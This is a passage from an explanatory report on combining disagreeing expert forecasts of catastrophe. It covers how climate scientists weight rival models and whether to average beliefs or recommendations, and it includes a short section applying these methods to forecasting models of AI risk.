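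A range also responds poorly to evidence. The two experts who gave yearly hazards of 20% and 0.1% can both keep their figures after five safe years, so the range stays the same. Those years change only how much weight each view deserves, which a range doesn't record. The decision-maker can deal with this by dropping a view if it gave what happened a low enough probability. The 20% view gave five safe years a one-in-three chance, which isn't low enough to drop it, but it gave twenty safe years a chance of only about 1%, which might be.

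Most seriously, a range doesn't show where most experts stand. Suppose A said 0.01% and the other four all said 20%. The range would be the same as before, but the linear pool would be 16% and the median 20%, and four of the five experts would recommend buying. A minister who saw only "0.01% to 20%" couldn't tell this panel from the original one.

### What to report

The remedy for most of these problems is to publish the individual estimates. With five experts they fit on one line, and with 200 they fit on a chart. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, also requires a well-defined question and a record of the experts' reasons, and it lets them give bounds if they can't give a single probability. A report on the safeguard might look like this, assuming that the test of a component discussed earlier is the main crux:

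| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the catastrophe, as defined, happen before the agreed date? |
| Individual estimates | A 0.01%, B 0.1%, C 0.5%, D 1%, E 20% |
| Reasons | A paragraph from each expert on the mechanism they rely on and what would change their mind |
| Main difference | Chance that the component fails its test: D about 1%, E about 39% |
| Range | 0.01% to 20%, covering everyone who passed the credibility screen |
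| Confidence | Low, because there is little direct evidence and the experts disagree |
| Break-even probability | 2%, which lies inside the range |
| Averages, with equal weights | Linear pool 4.3%, geometric pool 0.42% |

The averages come last because people who start from one number tend not to move far enough away from it. Morgan asks experts for their best estimate only at the end of an interview for this reason, and a minister who reads "4.3%" first will probably have the same trouble. The report should also warn readers not to use either average as a constant yearly hazard, and should keep each expert's figures available so that analysts can run longer projections separately for each view.

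## Weighting rival models: what climate science learned

The averages in that report give every expert the same weight. Climate scientists treated their models the same way for years, and many now want to stop. They have an advantage over most people who forecast catastrophes, because they can check part of each model's output against measurements, but they haven't agreed on what should replace equal weights.

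### One model, one vote

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Dozens of research groups have built one, and since 1995 the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has had them run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. Together, these models form a multi-model ensemble, meaning a collection of different models of the same system. The groups feed in the same future path of greenhouse gases, so disagreements about emissions can't affect the comparison. The projections still differ because the models respond differently and because each simulation has its own chance sequence of warm and cool years.

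The spread of an ensemble can't be read as a probability, because nobody drew its models at random from all those that might be right. Gavin Schmidt (2021), in *#NotAllModels*, looked at 50 models from the sixth phase of the project, CMIP6. Eight of them, or 16%, have a climate sensitivity above 5°C, meaning that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere eventually warms the world by more than that amount. Three of the eight came from one institution, the UK's Hadley Centre. If it had submitted only one of them, the share would have been six out of 48, or 12.5%, although nothing about the climate would have changed.

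Models from different institutions can also be related. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues explain in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (2020) that modelling groups share ideas, code and whole components, and sometimes start a new model as a branch of an old one. If two models share a faulty treatment of clouds, their agreement about clouds is very weak evidence that they are right. Keith's warning against counting the experts on each side therefore applies to models too.

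Climate scientists call giving every model equal weight "model democracy". Schmidt admits he used it despite good reasons not to. It did little harm with the previous generation of models, CMIP5, because their sensitivities ran from 2.1 to 4.6°C, which happened to be close to the range of 2 to 4.5°C that other evidence supported.

In CMIP6, by contrast, only 40 of Schmidt's 50 models had a climate sensitivity between 2 and 5°C, the range the IPCC judged very likely in its Sixth Assessment Report after combining several lines of evidence. Only 23 were within the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. People began to say that CMIP6 "ran hot", which Schmidt thinks is misleading because only some of the models did.

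Most of the hot models came from highly respected groups and reproduced today's climate very well, so they weren't obviously bad. Part of the case against them comes from the last ice age, when the world was about 5 to 7°C colder than now and had much less carbon dioxide in the air. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that is too sensitive makes the ice age colder than the physical traces of past temperatures allow. This kind of test helped researchers trace the high sensitivity of one hot model, CESM2, to flaws in how it represents small-scale physical processes. A known fault like this is a much better reason to discount a model than its distance from the average.

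### What the Sixth Assessment did

The IPCC stopped using a plain average of the models for its projections of global temperature. According to Schmidt, it in effect screened the models against observed temperatures and gave less weight to those with sensitivities outside the assessed range. It used methods from three publications, according to its data record. It then averaged the results with those of an emulator, a much simpler model set up to match the assessed sensitivity. The magazine Reason reports that the adjustments lowered the projected warming by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario.

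The hot models still contributed to the IPCC's maps of a world 1.5, 2 or 4°C warmer. In ClimateForesight's *The “hot model” problem*, the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather explains that researchers look at each model's world when it reaches 4°C, whatever the year, and that most surface impacts are very similar whether a model gets there early or late. But someone who has to finish a sea wall on time also needs to know the year, so they still have to choose between the models.

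*Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* with Hausfather as lead author, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC and weight their models. But Cedric Knight, a reader of Schmidt's post, worried that scientists were setting aside the highest projections without knowing why the models produced them, and that governments might be taking greater risks than the IPCC's summary suggested. He also asked why anyone would trust the hot models' rainfall maps if evidence from past climates counted against their temperatures.

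### How ClimWIP sets the weights

A screen that accepts or rejects each model has a sharp edge, so a model just inside it counts fully and one just outside counts for nothing. ClimWIP, short for "climate model weighting by independence and performance", gives each model a weight on a continuous scale. Brunner and colleagues applied it to 129 simulations from 33 CMIP6 models. Before rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1, the weight of model i is

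wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / [1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)]

Here Dᵢ is model i's distance from the observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j, and the sum covers all the other models. The widths σ_D and σ_S determine what counts as close.

The numerator gives more weight to models that resemble the real world. It equals 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, 0.37 for a model at a distance of σ_D, and 0.018 for a model at twice that distance. A model's weight therefore falls slowly at first and then very fast as its distance from the observations grows.

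Brunner and colleagues measured each model's distance from observations using records from 1980 to 2014. They compared maps of temperature and air pressure, maps of how much each varies from year to year, and the warming trend. The trend counts for half of the total. It is the best single guide to a model's future warming, but it is also the measure most affected by chance, since two simulations by the same model can differ about as much as two different models do. Including the other measures makes it less likely that a model gets a high weight because it matched the trend by luck.

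A small σ_D would give almost all the weight to a few models, and a large one would weight the models almost equally. To choose σ_D, Brunner and colleagues treated each model in turn as if it were the real world. They weighted the other models by how well they matched its "past", then checked whether its "future" fell within the middle 80% of the weighted projections. They chose 0.43, the smallest σ_D for which this happened for 80% of the models. A smaller value would have made the ranges too narrow.

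The denominator reduces the weight of models that duplicate others. Suppose two models are identical and all the others are very different from them. The distance between the two is zero, so the exponential for that pair is exp(0), or 1, and the exponentials for the other models are close to zero. The denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so each of the two gets half the weight it would have had alone, and together they count as one model. Three identical models would each get a third. If the two were σ_S apart, the denominator would be 1.37, and each would keep about 73% of the weight it would have had alone.

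Brunner and colleagues set σ_S to 0.54 by comparing simulations from the same model that differ only in their starting conditions. These are known copies, so the distances between them show how close copies typically are. The weighting fails to correct for copies if σ_S is far too small, because then no model counts as a copy of another, or far too large, because then they all do and every weight is divided by the same number.

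They also tested this part of the formula by adding duplicates. When they entered a second copy of MIROC6, a Japanese model unlike any of the others, the original lost almost half its weight and no other model lost any. When they duplicated a German model with many relatives, the original lost only about 20% of its weight, and several of its relatives lost some too. Most of these shared components with it, but MRI-ESM2-0 had no obvious connection.

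That last case points to a problem with judging models' independence by their results. Two models can produce similar results because one group borrowed the other's code, or because both groups worked separately and got the climate right. In the second case, agreement is evidence in the models' favour, and some other methods give more weight to models near the average. ClimWIP seems to identify related models well, because it always grouped together those known to share components or an origin. But documentation is a better guide to copying than results alone.

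The same correction is useful for a panel of people. Adding a second member of E's school to the safeguard panel raised the linear pool from 4.3% to 6.9%, and giving the two members one shared vote returns it to 4.3%. The correction can also favour the pessimist. Suppose A, B, C and D all turn out to have put their own inputs into one model, which E rejects. At the extreme, the four would share a single vote, raising the linear pool from 4.3% to 10.2% and the geometric pool from 0.42% to 1.9%, just below the break-even probability of 2%. That correction would be too strong in practice, since the four chose their inputs separately, but it shows why an organiser should look for shared assumptions on both sides.

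### What the weights did to the projections

With equal weights, the 33 models projected an average warming of 4.1°C between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 under a very-high-emissions scenario. Brunner and colleagues' weights reduced this to 3.7°C, with a likely range (the middle 66%) of 3.1 to 4.6°C. Under a low-emissions scenario, the average fell by only 0.1°C, to 1°C. The best-performing model got about four times an equal share of the weight, and the three worst got less than a twentieth of an equal share. The lower ends of the ranges hardly moved, so the weighting mainly removed high projections.

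Nobody can check a projection for 2100 yet, so Brunner and colleagues ran a second test in which they treated each of 27 models from the older CMIP5 generation as if it were the real world. For each one, they left out its direct relatives in CMIP6. Weighting improved the projections by about 17% on average, using a score that rewards forecasts for being both close to the outcome and suitably confident.

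In about 15% of cases, however, the weighted projections were worse than the unweighted ones, by as much as 25%. The worst result came when an older Japanese model, MIROC-ESM, was treated as the real world. Comparison with its simulated past gave more weight to models with less warming, which lowered the projection, but its simulated future was hotter than the unweighted average.

Someone planning for average conditions might accept a 15% chance of a somewhat worse forecast. Someone guarding against a catastrophe has more reason to worry about a case like MIROC-ESM, where weighting obscured a danger that would have been clearer in the unweighted ensemble. They should at least look at the unweighted high projections before using the weighted range.

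Another limit of the test is that it only shows how well the method works if the real climate behaves like one of the models. If every model leaves out the same process, all the pretend worlds leave it out too, and a better formula can't fix that.

### A different method and a higher estimate

*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) also weighted CMIP6 models by their fit to observations, but its estimate of the climate's response was higher than the IPCC's. Bayesian model averaging treats the models as rival hypotheses. Each model's weight is the probability that it is right, given the data, and the combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' forecasts.

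For each of 37 models, Jiang and colleagues fitted a straight line relating simulated temperature to the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. The slope is the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They then checked how well each line predicted the global temperatures measured from 2016 to 2024. Because there are nine years of data, their formula makes a model's weight inversely proportional to the ninth power of its typical error. A model whose errors are 10% larger than another's gets about 42% of the other's weight, and one whose errors are twice as large gets 1/512.

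The weighted average slope was 0.58°C, compared with the IPCC's 0.45°C. For the same projected emissions, Jiang and colleagues estimated median warming by 2100 at 2.67°C with their method and 2.39°C with the IPCC's figure. The 90% ranges, 2.12 to 3.34°C and 1.73 to 3.16°C, overlap a great deal. These temperatures aren't comparable with Brunner and colleagues' 3.7°C, which assumes very high emissions.

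| | Brunner and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 33 | 37 |
| Observations used for the weights | Temperature and air pressure maps and the warming trend, 1980–2014 | Global temperature, 2016–2024 |
| Closely related models | Share their weight | Each count in full |
| What they compare the result with | The same models, equally weighted | The IPCC's assessed response |
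| Effect of the weights | Lower warming | Higher warming |

The two results can look contradictory partly because they have different baselines. The IPCC had already discounted the hot models, so an estimate could easily be lower than the plain average of the ensemble and still higher than the IPCC's. But the baselines don't fully explain the difference, because Jiang and colleagues say their projections are also higher than those of the unweighted ensemble.

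Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of observations. Nine years is a short time to judge a climate model, because chance variation can easily make a good model look bad. Watson-Parris and colleagues also note that simulations following the CMIP6 emissions scenarios leave out the 2020 cut in the sulphur content of ships' fuel, which removed a slight cooling effect, and the water vapour that a volcano near Tonga put into the stratosphere in 2022. If these events made the real world warmer, a model that runs too hot could fit the measurements for the wrong reason.

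The treatment of related models may also matter. Jiang and colleagues gave a model no extra weight for having several simulations, but they counted CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM as two separate models, which according to Brunner and colleagues differ only in their atmospheres.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on data it hadn't used. They fitted it to the years up to 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021, predicted temperatures up to 2024, and found that its ranges were about right. Projecting backwards to 1961 also gave good results. These are real successes, but accurate forecasts over three to six years are weak evidence that the method will be accurate for 2100. For now, a policymaker who hears that scientists have "weighted the models by performance" should ask which observations they used, since the choice can push the answer up or down.

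### Weights for temperature and forecasts of rain

A farmer or a water company may care more about local rainfall than about the world's average temperature. In *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) tested whether weights based on past global temperature also improve other forecasts, and found that they do in some cases but not others.

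In the preprint of the same study, McDonnell and colleagues report that such weights improve predictions of global average rainfall. The weights also reduce errors in predicted future temperature across most regions. Predictions of regional rainfall clearly improve in some places but not in others. McDonnell and colleagues warn that using these weights without checking could bias projections.

The IPCC published adjusted projections of global temperature, but researchers who study local impacts, daily extremes or rainfall can't simply use those, as *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, a guest post for Carbon Brief, points out. *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles*, a US Geological Survey report, covers the options for these researchers. Jiang and colleagues summarise them as keeping all the models, dropping those outside the IPCC's ranges, using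 Bayesian weights, or studying fixed levels of warming instead of dates. Dropping models is the simplest method, but it may discard useful ones.

In 2021 Schmidt wrote that the Sixth Assessment had "finally buried" model democracy. Five years later, *ClimateBench v2.0*, which he co-wrote with Watson-Parris and many others, says the practice persists despite growing evidence that equal weights aren't the best choice. Both statements can be true, because the IPCC changed how it projects global temperature while much other research carried on as before. The paper also finds no consensus on how observations of today's climate should constrain projections in general.

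Their response is a standard set of tests for any climate model, including those that use machine learning. A model must first pass checks of basic physics, such as whether the energy entering and leaving the planet balances when nothing is pushing the climate to change. It is then scored against observations made after 2015, which its developers must not have used to build or adjust it. The last tests cover climates very different from today's, including the ice age. Models that learn from data must also predict the later part of an existing simulation from the earlier part.

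In an idealised experiment with one simulated world, adding the held-out years 2015 to 2025 to the earlier record roughly halved the variance of projected warming by 2050. Nearly all of the added information came from one number, the decade's average level of warming. But a better model can do worse than its rival on one number by chance, so Watson-Parris and colleagues do not rank models by it. They use it only to flag models that are inconsistent with observed warming.

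They also don't combine the scores into an overall grade. The Norwegian NorESM2-LM scored best on how the climate has changed since 2015. A related Norwegian model and CESM2 scored best on the spatial pattern of the recent climate, although CESM2 is one of the hot models. A single ranking would require deciding which test matters more.

Weighting models cannot correct an error that they all make in the same direction, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest predictions. Climate models have made such an error. From 2015 to 2024, the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off grew about twice as fast as the models predicted, and every model underestimated the growth.

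### Rival models of an AI catastrophe

People who disagree about AI risk have also begun to build models. The timelines forecast published with the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 estimates when AI will be able to do the work of the best human programmers, partly by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in the same year, simulates how investment in computing power, the automation of work and economic growth affect one another. Neither model's main output is the probability of a catastrophe. To estimate that, we would have to add assumptions about whether people could control such systems and how governments would react, which are among the things experts disagree about most.

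Climate scientists' use of common scenarios should carry over well to AI. If one model of AI risk assumes that computing power doubles every year and another assumes every three years, their results will differ even if they represent the dangers identically. An organiser could specify a few scenarios, each with a speed of AI progress, a level of government oversight and a response to the first serious accident, and ask every modelling team to run them all. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar with people in its 2026 survey, where it asked about slow and rapid AI progress separately. If two models still differed by a factor of a hundred under the same scenario, the difference would have to come from how they represent the danger.

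Discounting copies should also work for models of AI catastrophe, but the organiser would have to identify the copies differently. ClimWIP can compare two climate models at thousands of points on a map, while a model of AI catastrophe may produce only a few numbers, which two unrelated models could easily share by chance. It would make more sense to compare the data and assumptions that the teams list in their documentation. For example, any other forecast that extrapolates METR's measurements shares some evidence with the *AI 2027* forecast, so an error in those measurements would affect both. GATE starts largely from computing power, so it adds more to the *AI 2027* forecast than another such extrapolation would.

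Weighting by fit to past observations mostly does not carry over to AI catastrophe. The numerator of the ClimWIP formula uses each model's distance from observations, and no AI catastrophe has happened. As with Stoto's accident-free years, every model that gives a low yearly probability fits a record without catastrophes almost equally well. Suppose the whole period estimated in the safeguard example passes without a catastrophe. A gave this a probability of 99.99% and E gave it 80%, so Bayes' rule would reduce E's weight only from 20% to about 17%. The new weights would also come too late for the decision.

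We could instead weight the models by how well they predict things that do have a record, such as the results of AI systems on standard tests or the growth of spending on computing. But McDonnell and colleagues found that weights based on global temperature were an unreliable guide to regional rainfall, even though the same physical laws govern both. The link between predicting test results and predicting whether people will lose control of AI is much weaker, which is a reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and views about long-term risk, which suggests the same caution.

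Those records are still useful for catching clear failures. If a model's probability of catastrophe depends on very fast progress by 2027 and that progress doesn't happen, the team behind it should have to revise it. Watson-Parris and colleagues use the average level of warming this way, to identify models that fail without ranking the rest. For the check to be fair, the teams would have to publish their interim predictions in advance and let someone else score them before making any adjustments.

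Organisers could also try the test with pretend worlds. They would treat one AI model as the truth, give the others its simulated results up to, say, 2030, and see whether weights based on those results improved predictions of what happened later in that world. If the weights didn't help, the organisers would know not to base weights on those interim results. As with climate models, a good result would be less conclusive, because all the models might have left out the same danger.

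Without such evidence, weighting experts heavily by performance could do a lot of harm. If E's view got a twentieth of the weight of each other expert's, roughly what the worst-fitting climate models received, the linear pool in the safeguard example would fall from 4.3% to 0.64%, and the decision-maker would go without the safeguard. Brunner and colleagues had 35 years of global measurements to justify weights that small. Nobody has similar evidence about E, so it is better to start with equal weight for each independent line of reasoning and reduce it only for a view that fails a specific test.

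## Combining beliefs first or recommendations first

A decision-maker who gives the five experts equal weight must still choose whether to combine their probabilities or their recommendations. They can average the probabilities and pick the best action for that average (aggregate-then-decide), or let each expert work out what to do and then combine the recommendations (decide-then-aggregate). On the safeguard panel, the linear pool leads to buying the safeguard, but the experts vote four to one against buying it.

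The vote leaves out how much each expert thinks is at stake:

| Expert | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected net gain from buying | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −19.9 | Against |
| B | 1 | −19 | Against |
| C | 5 | −15 | Against |
| D | 10 | −10 | Against |
| E | 200 | +180 | For |
| Average or total | 43.2 | +23.2 | 4 to 1 against |

The four opponents' expected net losses from buying add up to 63.9 units, while E expects a gain of 180. E would have voted the same way with a credence of 2.1%, which would have made the expected gain only 1 unit.

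If the experts report their net gains instead of voting, the average is +23.2 and the decision-maker buys, even though each expert still evaluates the purchase separately. Voting and averaging give different answers because a vote reduces each evaluation to yes or no.

### When the order makes no difference

Let pᵢ(s) be the probability that expert i gives to state of the world s, u(a, s) the value of taking action a in that state, and wᵢ the expert's weight. Expert i's expected value for the action is the sum of pᵢ(s)u(a, s) over all the states. The weighted average of the experts' expected values is then

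Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₛ pᵢ(s)u(a, s)] = Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(s)] u(a, s)

Both sides of the equation add the same products in a different order. The bracket on the right is the linear pool, so the average of the experts' expected values always equals the expected value under their averaged beliefs. That is why both calculations gave the same expected loss for the safeguard panel.

The equality holds only if all the experts value the outcomes in the same way, each expert's weight stays the same across actions, and both stages use an ordinary weighted average. If we instead combine the five beliefs with the geometric pool, the expected loss is about 4.2, far below the 43.2 we get by averaging the experts' own expected losses.

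Taking the median probability is harmless in the safeguard example, because the median expected loss of 5 is 1,000 times the median probability of 0.5%. With more than two outcomes, taking the median probability of each can lead to a bad decision. Suppose one expert gives a 40% chance to a mild accident that costs 100, another gives a 4% chance to a severe accident that costs 1,000, and a third expects no accident. The expected losses are 40, 40 and 0, so the median is 40, and two of the three experts would pay 20 for protection. But the median probability of each accident is zero, so a decision-maker who relied on those medians would see no danger, and would do better to follow the majority's recommendation to buy protection.

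### Groups that differ in their values

The order matters even with ordinary averages when people disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose one affected group gives it a 10% chance and puts the loss at 100 units, and another gives it a 0.1% chance and puts the loss at 10,000. Each group has an expected loss of 10, so neither would pay 20 for a safeguard. A decision-maker who averages the probabilities to 5.05% and the losses to 5,050 gets an expected loss of about 255, and so would buy the safeguard even though neither group wants it at that price.

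Economists have proved that this problem has no general solution. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) summarises the history. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered groups whose members share the same probabilities but want different things. He showed that if such a group follows its members whenever they all agree (the Pareto condition), it must value each outcome at a weighted sum of the members' values. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, found that this result fails when the members' probabilities differ too. Hylland and Zeckhauser considered groups that combine beliefs and values separately, as in the example above. Mongin's result covers any group that maximises expected value using its own probabilities and values.

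A version for two people takes only a few lines. Let their probabilities be p₁ and p₂ and their values u₁ and u₂. The group has its own probabilities P and, following Harsanyi, values outcomes at au₁ + bu₂. Its expected value for an action is therefore

a Σ Pu₁ + b Σ Pu₂

To follow every unanimous preference, the group must also rank actions by a weighted sum of the two people's own expected values:

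c Σ p₁u₁ + d Σ p₂u₂

If u₁ and u₂ can vary independently, these expressions match for every possible action only if aP = cp₁ and bP = dp₂ in every state. Probabilities add up to 1, so a = c and b = d. P therefore equals p₁ unless a is zero, and p₂ unless b is zero. When the two people's probabilities differ, P cannot equal both, so a or b must be zero, which gives one person no weight.

The safeguard panel avoids this problem because its members measure the loss the same way. With u₁ = u₂, the group only needs (a + b)P to equal cp₁ + dp₂, and a linear pool satisfies that. This is a good reason to ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe with an agreed definition, and to decide separately how bad it would be.

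### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The impossibility results matter only if a group ought to follow every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that it shouldn't. In their example, two gentlemen both want to fight a duel because each wants to win and thinks he will.

Suppose each man thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, and values winning at 1 and losing at −5. Each then expects a gain of 0.4 from the duel. They can't both be right, since their chances of winning would add up to 180%. If each had an even chance, each would expect a loss of 2. An onlooker who stops the duel overrides a unanimous preference, but the men agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. This is spurious unanimity, agreement on an action or its expected value reached from incompatible beliefs.

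Gilboa and his co-authors would therefore apply the Pareto condition only to choices about which people hold the same beliefs. With that restriction, the group can use a weighted average of its members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their values. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a different test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), under which a single belief must be able to justify the preference for everyone. The duel fails this test because each man would need at least a five-in-six chance of winning, and no single belief can give both men that chance.

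The two tests can give different results. The two groups that refused the safeguard disagreed about the probability, so the 2004 condition doesn't require the decision-maker to follow them. But if both groups put the probability at 0.1%, their expected losses would be 0.1 and 10, and both would still refuse. Their refusal therefore passes the 2013 test, which makes it harder to justify buying the safeguard against their wishes.

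*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) shows that even when experts agree on the relevant probabilities, the restricted Pareto condition can force a choice that they would all reject if they pooled their private information. Suppose a pump has one of three faults. One inspector has ruled out the first fault and another has ruled out the third. Each considers the two remaining faults equally likely, so both give the second fault a 50% chance. A repair would save 20 units if the pump had the first or third fault but lose 10 if it had the second. Each inspector expects a gain of 5 and recommends the repair. Their combined information, however, shows that the pump has the second fault, so the repair would lose 10 units.

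A manager who saw only the two recommendations would have no warning, but one who saw the full probabilities could notice that each inspector had given a different fault a probability of zero, and ask why. The linear pool would still favour the repair, because it gives the second fault only 50%. The geometric pool would give it 100%. That figure is right here because the zeros come from real knowledge, but it would be wrong if either inspector had been careless.

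### Disagreement aversion

Spurious unanimity can also arise among experts who want the same thing. In *Disagreement Aversion* (2022), Bommier, Fabre and colleagues describe a chief executive considering a project that would gain 10 in a good state of the world, lose 10 in a bad one, and break even in a neutral one. One expert is certain of the neutral state. Another rules it out and thinks the good and bad states are equally likely. Both put the project's expected return at zero, the same as doing nothing.

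A chief executive who averages the experts' expected returns is indifferent. But the first expert may be right that the project can't make money and the second right that it could well lose money, in which case the project is worse than either expert thinks. Bommier and colleagues use the term "disagreement aversion" for a preference for options whose range of outcomes the experts agree on. This goes further than ordinary ambiguity aversion, which in most models has no effect when the experts agree on an option's expected value.

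They capture this preference by combining the beliefs cautiously, separately for each option. For each possible level of return, the decision-maker takes the experts' probabilities that the option will do at least that well. They then combine these into a figure below the ordinary average, unless the experts agree. Suppose the chief executive gives the lower probability three-quarters of the weight:

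| Return of at least | First expert | Second expert | Ordinary average | Cautious combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| +10 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The cautious column implies a 37.5% chance of losing 10 and a 12.5% chance of gaining 10, for an expected return of −2.5, so the chief executive turns the project down. If they had first calculated each expert's expected return and then applied the same caution to the two results, they would have combined zero with zero and been indifferent. Bommier and colleagues prove that the two orders always give the same result only when the combination is an ordinary weighted average.

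In the original safeguard example, the order makes no difference even with this kind of caution, because going without the safeguard leads only to the best outcome or the worst. The order would matter if some accidents were small. Suppose one expert is certain that going without the safeguard would lead to a loss of exactly 20, while another gives a 2% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise expects no loss. Both estimates give an expected loss of 20, the same as the safeguard's price. If, at each level of loss, three-quarters of the weight goes to the lower of the two experts' probabilities that the loss will be no greater than that, the expected loss without the safeguard is 29.8, so a disagreement-averse decision-maker buys it.

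This method violates the Pareto condition. Suppose the chief executive's project also has a guaranteed bonus of 1. Both experts now put its expected return at +1 and recommend it, but its cautious value is −1.5, so the chief executive still refuses. A public official who did this would have to explain rejecting what every adviser recommended. Bommier and colleagues keep a weaker form of unanimity. If every expert thinks that one option is at least as likely as another to reach each level of return, the decision-maker must consider it at least as good.

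Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely it is that one of the experts is right. Bommier and colleagues accept that the Pareto condition seems natural if one of them must be. Disagreement aversion makes more sense if probably none of them is right and the truth could combine the bad news from several forecasts, which often seems plausible for an unprecedented catastrophe. Their method also behaves more predictably in the applications they study, where more disagreement aversion always leads to more cautious choices, such as larger cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. When a decision-maker instead applies caution to the experts' expected values, more caution can lead to smaller cuts.

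Mudekereza's planner also worries that everyone's beliefs are distorted, but under one version of the Pareto condition it adopts a single person's beliefs instead of blending them, partly because a mixture has less evidence behind it than the models that went into it. Under another version, the planner can combine beliefs if people have different values and some of them share at least one belief that they consider plausible. The safeguard experts have identical values and five different figures, so they meet neither requirement. "Be robust to error" is an incomplete instruction, because reasonable ways of making it precise can lead to opposite treatments of the same panel.

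### What probabilities and recommendations leave out

Experts' beliefs are evidence as well as opinions, and both orders of combination can waste some of that evidence. Suppose three experts start from a 0.5% chance of the catastrophe, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each ends up at about 1.5% and recommends going without the safeguard. But if the three pieces are independent, together they multiply the starting odds by 27, raising the probability to about 12%. The experts unanimously recommend against buying the safeguard even though their combined evidence strongly supports it. Averaging their probabilities in a linear pool also gives about 1.5% and leads to the same mistake.

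To correct this, the decision-maker needs to know where the experts started and how far their evidence overlaps. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for a simple model in which every pair of experts' evidence has the same correlation, ρ. It adds up the n experts' changes in log-odds, divides the total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and adds the result to the starting log-odds. For the three experts, a ρ of 0 gives the 12% above, a ρ of 0.5 gives about 2.5%, and a ρ of 1 gives 1.5%. Buying is right as long as ρ is below about 0.68. The decision-maker could not do this calculation with only the experts' recommendations.

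The safeguard experts have already shared their evidence with each other, so multiplying their odds together as if each had found something new would be a serious mistake.

Experts' probabilities can leave out useful information even when every expert is perfectly calibrated. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two experts and three equally likely situations. The first expert can't tell the first situation from the second, and says 30% in both and 70% in the third. The second expert recognises the first situation and says 10%, but can't tell the second from the third and says 60% in both. The true probability must therefore be 10% in the first situation and 70% in the third. It must be 50% in the second, because the first two average 30%. So when the experts say 30% and 60%, the true probability is 50%, although their average is 45%. When they say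 30% and 10%, it is 10%. The decision-maker can work this out only by knowing which situations each expert confuses.

Recommendations leave out more than beliefs do, because they don't show whether the case for an action is weak or strong. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) compares flawless advisers with erratic ones on whether to buy a stock. A flawless adviser says "sell" whether the expected payoff from buying is slightly negative or terrible. An erratic adviser, who sometimes goes against the odds, says "buy" about 27% of the time when the payoff is slightly negative and less than 1% of the time when it is terrible. The number of "buy" recommendations from a group of erratic advisers therefore helps indicate how bad the expected payoff is. In the example, following one erratic adviser earns 0.43 on average, compared with 0.5 for a flawless one.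 But a team of erratic advisers earns 0.51 when their recommendations are ideally combined, while a team of flawless advisers still earns 0.5.

Huang and colleagues also prove that majority voting gives the best worst-case guarantee when the advisers are erratic enough, but isn't the best rule for flawless ones. They assume that the advisers' evidence is independent and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but in the safeguard example, a missed catastrophe is far worse than an unnecessary purchase. A decision-maker who can ask how strong the case is also doesn't need erratic advisers to find out.

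A decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is, but not how the sources overlap, may do best to use only one. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, prove this for two states and two actions. In their example, doctors decide whether to treat a patient who is equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment is worth 30 for Covid and −20 for flu. The doctors don't know how often coughs and fevers occur together, because nobody has studied it. Deciding by cough alone guarantees an average payoff of 8.5, deciding by fever alone guarantees 6.5, and no rule that uses both can guarantee more than 8.5. If there is a separate treatment for flu, the doctors can do better by using cough to decide on one treatment and fever to decide on the other.

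Under the same assumptions, following a unanimous recommendation is safe in the worst case. Doing so failed with the three experts above because their evidence was independent, but a decision-maker who didn't know how much their evidence overlapped couldn't have counted on that. The result is hard to apply to persistent disagreement about a catastrophe because there is rarely a record showing which source is best.

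*Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) shows that when a decision-maker has only two experts' yes-or-no recommendations and no track records, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than always following the same expert, unless we assume something about how the experts' evidence is related. Without such an assumption, asking each expert to predict the other's recommendation doesn't help. It can help if their evidence is independent, because the decision-maker can then side with whoever predicted the other better.

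### Votes on regulatory committees

Many official panels vote anyway, including some that advise on whether to authorise a drug. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem, who has studied such panels, traces the disagreements that remain after discussion to differences in how members assess the risk or in how much risk they consider acceptable.

A vote on recommendations mixes the experts' probabilities with their judgments of how bad the catastrophe would be. If C and D thought it would be ten times as bad as the decision-maker does, they would join E, and the panel would vote three to two for the safeguard, even though no expert's probability had changed.

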